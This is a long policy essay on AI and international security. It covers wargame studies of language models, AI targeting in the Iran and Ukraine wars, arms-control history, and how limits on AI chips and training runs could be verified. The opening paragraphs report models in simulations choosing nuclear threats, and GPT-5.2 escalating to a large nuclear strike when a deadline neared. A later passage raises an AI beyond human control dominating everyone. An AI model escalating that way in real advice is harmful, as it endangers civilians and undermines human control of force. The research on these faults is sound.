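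Deadlines made a great difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, because it escalated sharply when time was running out. In one of them it acted with restraint for many turns, then ordered a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down. Payne notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' stories.

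In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions about scenarios written by experts, instead of having them play a game. They shuffled the possible answers and repeated every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

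Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games averaged about 30 moves, and a 1.9% chance of nuclear use on each move would lead to it in 44% of games that long. The rest may come from the design. Payne's games always produced a winner, and in some scenarios the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time.

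These experiments can expose faults in a model before an armed force relies on it, such as turning aggressive near a deadline or giving different advice when asked the same question twice. But they can't show how often real leaders would escalate, because the models don't risk death or disgrace and no general can refuse their orders. The models also learned about war from books, and Rivera and colleagues suspect that scholars write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate. No one can check the results against history either, since no crisis between major powers has led to nuclear use. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for calibrating AI players and running wargames repeatedly as controlled experiments.

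### AI in combat in 2025 and 2026

In the war against Iran, AI has mainly helped people choose targets. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence into ranked lists of targets. Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude. It also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike, The Decoder reports. Humans still decided whether to fire, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

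US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. Spending 20 minutes checking each of the first 1,000 targets would take one officer about 42 eight-hour shifts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, so mistakes will follow.

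On the first day a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed.

Faster targeting did not bring the US a quick victory over Iran. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning. That mistake could start a war if a government attacks because it expects AI to make the fighting short.

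Brennan adds that Israel has for years used systems such as Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets, and that US forces reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen. In all these cases, a person approves the targets the software proposes, at least formally.

In Ukraine, AI software often runs on the weapon itself. With many drones, an operator marks a target on the screen and the drone then follows it, even if jamming cuts the link. This is assisted attack, because a person chooses the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that one of these drones, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to its maker, but that drones piloted by people all the way still caused most casualties.

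On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had only sent it to the area and that its software had then picked the target, probably propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Debris from this and other attacks included small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The lack of antennas is good evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end of their flights. The claim about what the software chose is less certain and comes from one side in the war.

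Ukraine may have crossed the same line earlier. Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi says that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a trial about two years before *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) reported his account. Experts also disagree about Ukraine's Hornet drone. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that it can find targets by itself after being launched towards an area. But according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Ukrainian military analyst describes it as locking on to a target that a person has picked. Both accounts could be right if crews use the drone in different ways.

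No major power is known to have attacked another because of an AI system in these wars. Political leaders ordered the attack on Iran, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine began in 2022 with almost none of this technology. The closest test came in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 military aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said some drones used AI to finish their routes after losing the signal. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia, China and the United States have not fought one another directly, so nobody has seen what happens when two major powers' autonomous forces meet.

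### Why AI might calm a crisis

Losing a machine may create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a strike that he said could have killed 150 people, because he considered it out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But governments may shoot at uncrewed aircraft more readily, and send them where they would not risk a pilot. Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter better, probably because the lives at stake make a commitment more believable.

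Better information could also prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. CSIS argues that information that reduces uncertainty should support deterrence. It also expects an algorithm trained on past crises to treat war as rare and so be slow to predict it.

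CSIS tested part of this argument in 2023 with two games and 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. It told a randomly chosen group of players how advanced their nuclear-armed rival's AI was and left the others uncertain. In the first round, players chose three of 24 responses to a crisis, and the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. With so few players, the games could have missed a moderate effect. Because the games varied what players knew about the rival's AI, they also could not show whether using AI makes a crisis worse. Players who did not know the rival's abilities said clearer information would make the situation more stable.

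Nuclear weapons are where leaders have the most reason to keep control. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will decide on nuclear use, and CSIS doubts that any senior leader would hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. This makes an automated launch unlikely, but it does much less to stop leaders from trusting AI too much, because a president can make the final decision personally and still rely on an assessment that software wrote.

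A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence without being its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen an old source of conflict.

### Comparing military use with the race

Military use is the more likely of the two dangers to cause a serious incident in the next few years, because armed forces have already fielded the systems and the errors are familiar. A preventive attack on a rival's AI project requires a government to believe that a decisive advantage is close, and few appear to believe that now. The political scientist James Johnson, whom Payne cites, argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine nuclear deterrence. Wong and colleagues add the risk of inadvertent escalation between conventional forces. Most incidents would probably stop well short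 of war between major powers.

The worst outcome of military use is a nuclear war. The race could also lead to one, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it could let one state, or an AI that nobody controls, dominate everyone else. If they are right about what superintelligence could do, the race is the more severe danger. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, much of the difference disappears, although his argument does not address the danger of an AI beyond human control.

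Governments have much less time to react to a military incident than to an AI project. A clash between drones could spread in minutes, whereas training runs and data centres take months or years. But the extra time helps only if governments recognise the danger, and they have no agreed sign that an AI project has become a threat.

A military deployment is also easier to undo than a lead in AI. A defence minister can order crews to switch off an automatic mode, and a government can apologise for a drone that fired by mistake. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a decisive advantage might last indefinitely. Military use therefore deserves more urgent attention. The case for giving the AI race more weight overall depends on whether a lead could become permanent.

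## What does the history of arms control show about limiting inputs and prohibiting uses?

Governments have tried to limit dangerous weapons through agreements, some restricting materials, factories or stockpiles and others prohibiting commanders from using existing weapons in certain ways. A few of these agreements collapsed soon after a war began, while others have lasted for decades.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference by how desirable states find a limit and how feasible it is. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, and whether each side can check that the other is complying. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

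Whether states give up a weapon usually depends on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job. Gas has some military value, since an enemy in masks sees, breathes and shoots less well, but most states have given it up.

During a war, fear of retaliation matters more than law. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

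Scharre coded more than 40 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. These are some of his results:

| Kind of limit | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on use | Gas (1925), blinding lasers (1995) | Largely successful; successful |
| Use allowed under conditions | Submarines (1930, 1936), land mines (1980), incendiary weapons (1980) | Failed; unsuccessful; mixed |
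| Limits on what states may hold | Warships (1922), missile defences (1972), intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Short-lived; the other two worked during the Cold War, then collapsed |
| Limits on spread | Nuclear weapons (1970), chemical and biological technology (1985), missiles (1987) | First two generally successful; some success with missiles |
| Restraint without an agreement | Anti-satellite weapons, neutron bombs | Successful, though the first is now under threat |

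Total bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Scharre and Lamberth think this is because a total ban gives enemies a limit that both can recognise without talking. Complicated rules worked in the American-Soviet missile treaties, but those involved only two main parties and applied in peacetime.

Whether a limit on weapons is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties on gas and bombing, while Washington and Moscow, without signing an agreement, held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons. This comparison probably makes unwritten restraint look more effective than it is, though, because an unspoken understanding that failed would have left no text for historians to count.

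Scharre's coding is also generous in places. He rates the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as generally successful, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. The ban was easiest to keep for countries that didn't expect to need mines.

### Rules on use in wartime

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine in the same way a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

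The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint more to experience than to law. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, without breaking the stalemate, and each side knew that the other would retaliate with gas. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

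Thomas Schelling thought simplicity also helped, because "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom that "no gas" avoids.

Limits on submarine warfare broke down when obeying them put the submarine's crew in danger. Maritime law allowed a warship to sink a merchant vessel only after warning it and making sure that its crew was safe. But a submarine survives by hiding and has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the rule at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Surfacing to give a warning then became very dangerous, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without one. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

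A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail for the same reason. A drone that waits for approval needs a radio link, and if the enemy jams it, a crew that obeys the rule can't use the drone to attack.

Restraint in bombing cities failed by accident. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw almost at once, but Poland could hardly retaliate, and Hitler held back from British cities. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. The rule depended on bombers finding their targets in the dark, which they often could not do. Automated targeting could bring back the problem of accidental violations.

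The ban on blinding lasers has held since 1995. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power, so engineers can't make it obsolete with a new kind of laser. Armies may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy, which gives them much of the military benefit. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would be similarly narrow, and few leaders want that capability anyway. But soldiers can tell when they have been blinded, whereas Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could observe AI's role in nuclear command and control.

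### Materials, missiles and suppliers

The best-known input control covers fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, the inspectors aim to notice within about a month that a significant quantity is missing.

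Large plants are harder to monitor. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. Scharre and Lamberth call this a tremendous success and attribute it partly to the difficulty of building a bomb.

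The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals involved, sorting them into three schedules, with looser controls on those that have more civilian uses. The first schedule contains substances with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them for purposes such as research. The third includes phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit if output exceeds 200 tonnes. The convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles, although Syria used gas both before and after it joined.

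Missile treaties limited finished weapons, but they show how long a limit on capability can last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration used the negotiations to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once, so a government can want a treaty for reasons its partner would not welcome. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

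The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both ended partly because of countries that had not signed them. The United States left the first in 2002 because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran. It left the second in 2019 over Russian violations, though both Russian and American officials had also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington protects the arms control process by overlooking violations, and keeps obeying agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case partly supports this. Russia's forbidden tests came to light in 2012, but Washington made no formal accusation until 2014 and stayed in the treaty for another five years. It did eventually withdraw, however, and by then the treaty had kept a class of missiles out of Europe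 for most of three decades.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also expired in February 2026. The two governments had extended it for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023.

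Supplier clubs are looser arrangements in which governments that make a sensitive technology agree not to sell it freely, usually without a binding treaty. The Australia Group began in 1985, after investigators found that Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade. Its members require licences for exports of these ingredients and of equipment that could make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, and its 35 member governments agree to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

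Scharre and Lamberth distinguish the Australia Group from the missile regime by their members' motives. The Australia Group restricts weapons that its members have already given up, whereas many members of the missile regime have the missiles themselves. Scharre and Lamberth call clubs like the missile regime "security cartels", a term that also fits CoCom, the West's Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc.

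In either kind of club, outsiders are usually a bigger problem than cheating, because members have their own reasons to keep the technology from others. China and Iran, which do not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, now export armed drones, and commercial drone parts are widely sold. According to Scharre and Lamberth, such clubs at best slow the spread of a technology.

### The danger of opening the door to inspectors

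Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states reach few agreements because they refuse inspections that would make them easier to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They argue that fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the shortage of agreements, because a state could easily prove its honesty by letting its rival look everywhere.

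Their model has one state that could secretly build a weapon and a rival that watches it. In each period, the builder's effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. *S* is what the two sides save together by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what the builder would gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of one period's work. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal can deter cheating only if

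[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the largest reward the rival could offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance includes λ because the rival finds out about the cheating once the weapon is finished.

If *S* = 2, *G* = 8, *k* = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the rival must have at least a 22% chance of detecting the unfinished weapon in each period. If the builder worked twice as fast (λ = 0.2) and nothing else changed, the rival would need about a 63% chance.

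An arms agreement with inspections must allow enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival learns enough to do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Such an agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

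They apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its forbidden programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

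The same trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Checking aircraft would have meant visiting factories that could switch from civilian to military production, and Britain's Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

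Better-designed inspections can make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anytime, anywhere, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

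Coe and Vaynman's archival evidence is strong on what officials feared, but it doesn't always show that those fears were justified. The Soviet leadership concluded in the 1980s that its generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that political shifts such as new leadership or social unrest can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

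### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's civilian uses affect this trade-off. When outsiders can't easily tell its military and civilian versions apart, a rival needs closer inspection to catch cheating. That inspection reveals more unrelated secrets if the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely.

They coded 24 weapons technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed over time. Examples from each group are:

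| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various ways of checking | Warships and tanks: treaties that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: no lasting limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and three rounds of talks failed. By 1984 the Reagan administration had told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that opening satellites to inspection would create an unacceptable risk.

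Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a state's tanks or aircraft, so states could let inspectors in. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would make a Soviet attack less likely.

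The two theories explain one important case differently. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, yet the superpowers limited them in 1972 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened in the same years, so the case can't show which mattered more. For AI, the first explanation would favour better monitoring equipment, while the second would favour making restricted hardware or facilities look different from ordinary ones.

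Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because the difference between military and civilian systems often lies in their code, and because armed forces and companies will use the technology almost everywhere. They recommend rules on behaviour, which has effects others can see, instead of limits on capabilities.

The advice to regulate behaviour looks optimistic given the wartime record, since the failed rules on submarines and bombing were of that kind. It is more promising in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth suggest, for example, that states could agree on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels. A captain could see a breach, and states would give up little by complying when they were not at war.

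### Do input controls do better?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than the old rules on submarines, but the two dealt with different weapons. Negotiators controlled the ingredients of nuclear bombs because bombs were hard to make and few countries could do it. They wrote rules on the use of submarines and aircraft because many navies and air forces already had them. The Missile Technology Control Regime also controls inputs, and it has struggled because drones became cheap.

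The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest counterexample. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, so it applies long before anyone could use them. But it has no inspectors, and the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while building a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as the only agreement in their dead zone, and a flawed one. Scharre still rates it generally successful because most states have avoided these weapons.

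Limits on production may also last only while nobody outside them is a threat. From 1607 Japan's Tokugawa government brought its gunsmiths under state control and kept gun production tiny for about 250 years. Japan faced no serious foreign threat until 1853, when American warships arrived and found coastal guns more than 200 years old. England's Henry VIII also restricted guns, but he dropped the restrictions in 1543, when he went to war with France.

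Input controls have worked best when the input was scarce, few states could make it and civilians needed little of it, so history does not show that they succeed in general. Rules on use have worked best when they banned something completely and armed forces could manage without it.

### How chips differ from uranium

Today's advanced chips meet the first two of those conditions because few firms can make them. They also share an advantage with fissile material. Coe and Vaynman judge a ban on producing that material easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because enrichment plants and reactors are large, slow and few, while bomb assembly is small-scale and easy to hide. Training a frontier model is similar to producing the material. Putting a model into a drone is more like assembling the bomb, and inspectors who examined the drone's code would also learn how to defeat it.

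Vaynman and Volpe's findings don't apply directly to chips. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data because a chip is not a weapon in itself. They add that no international agreement has limited most of the technologies they excluded, and that including these would have overstated the support for their theory.

Even so, their theory is discouraging, because armies and a vast number of civilian users need the same chips. The answer may be to control quantity instead of purpose. A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run would apply to everyone, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was military. They would still have to enter data centres, which would risk exposing commercial and perhaps military secrets. A limit that covered only the few largest sites would expose much less than one that required tracking every chip.

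Physics sets roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. AI has no such constant. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²³ five years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and each cut would cover many more companies that had nothing to do with the original danger.

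A country would also be more tempted to cheat with legal chips than with legal uranium. Low-enriched reactor fuel has to be processed further before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice, whereas a country with a large stock of permitted chips could start a forbidden training run by loading different software. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ would be high, and the country's rivals would need to be very good at detecting violations.

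Undoing a violation would also be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, and inspectors could check its account of the uranium. A government that agreed to delete a forbidden AI model could keep a copy on a disk.

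## How could limits on chips and training runs be checked?

Checking a limit on AI would mean counting chips and working out what they had computed. Inspectors at a nuclear plant weigh the plutonium and compare the result with the plant's records, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. Companies and governments can already do part of the counting, but no government has yet opened its AI data centres to a rival's inspectors.

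### Why compute is easier to check than software

Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power, or compute, attractive as a point of control. Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, linked to work as one system, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit,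 2023).

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the compute that a cloud company's customer has used:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that real software achieves. Suppose 100,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Shavit uses for an H100, and run at 40% utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days. A limit on total FLOP restricts how many chips an owner can use for how long, whereas a limit on FLOP per second restricts how much computing the owner could do at any moment.

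The result depends on developers reporting the inputs honestly. Chips do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to specify the number format. Utilisation depends on the software and is harder to establish. If a developer declared 40% but achieved 50%, its run would be a quarter larger than inspectors believed.

### Knowing where the chips are

Shavit's paper was an early attempt to design an inspection system based on this arithmetic, and later designs draw on it. The system starts with a directory of who owns each AI chip. Monitors would count chips at the factories, follow them through packaging and shipping, and record each chip's serial number and buyer. Owners would report resales and losses. No such international directory exists, and a new one would start with a large backlog of chips already shipped. *Verifying International Agreements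 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. One method is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles away.

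Location checks may soon become American law. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or auditing advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress still had to pass the package.

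The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

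The bill could also lead to weak checks. The House committee's version of March 2026 gave the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, and the final text may differ, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

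Nvidia has meanwhile begun to introduce its own system. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on each server collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, the system can also produce cryptographic evidence that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that its staff will also visit customers after delivery. It has not announced a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, penalties for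 refusing.

Coverage of 100,000 processors is small compared with the four million shipped in 2023. The tool also serves an American policy of denial by helping Washington check where American chips have gone. Because the software reports to Nvidia, Beijing would have little reason to trust it to check a mutual limit, just as Washington would have little reason to trust software that reported to Huawei.

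Satellite images and power records can be checked with less cooperation. Sastry and colleagues think most data centres are probably easy to identify from above, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. By the same calculation as for the smaller cluster, 100,000 H100s would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling. Infrared images can show waste heat, and grid connections require permits and money. Inspectors could use these signs to identify a data centre but would learn little about what it was computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined builder could hide a site from them.

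### Inspecting a sample

Knowing where all the world's chips are would not show how they are used. Baker and colleagues, mostly at RAND, divide the problem into four questions: whether declared computations happened as declared, whether they obeyed the rules, whether known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether undeclared data centres exist. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so a system that answered one of these questions badly would fail even if it answered the other three perfectly.

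Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner misused 1% of its chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the owner had 50,000 chips or five million.

This calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the owner can neither predict the selection nor swap chips after it, and that a check always recognises misuse. If a check recognised misuse only half the time, inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same confidence. If the misused chips were missing from the list, no number of checks would find them. In general, finding at least one misused chip with probability *p* takes

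*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *xq*)

checks, where *x* is the share of chips misused and *q* is the chance that a check on a misused chip recognises it.

The share of chips that a run uses matters most. One per cent of ten million chips is 100,000, enough for the month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller runs are much harder to detect. Shavit considered a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. His guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a record made before a run passed the limit would not show a violation. In a run of twice the limit, the FLOP beyond the limit would occupy only about 1,300 chips for 30 days, or 0.013% of the total.

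To find such a run within a month of its end with 90% probability, inspectors would need about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The comparison is encouraging, but the 232 excludes the staff who would keep the directory and analyse the evidence.

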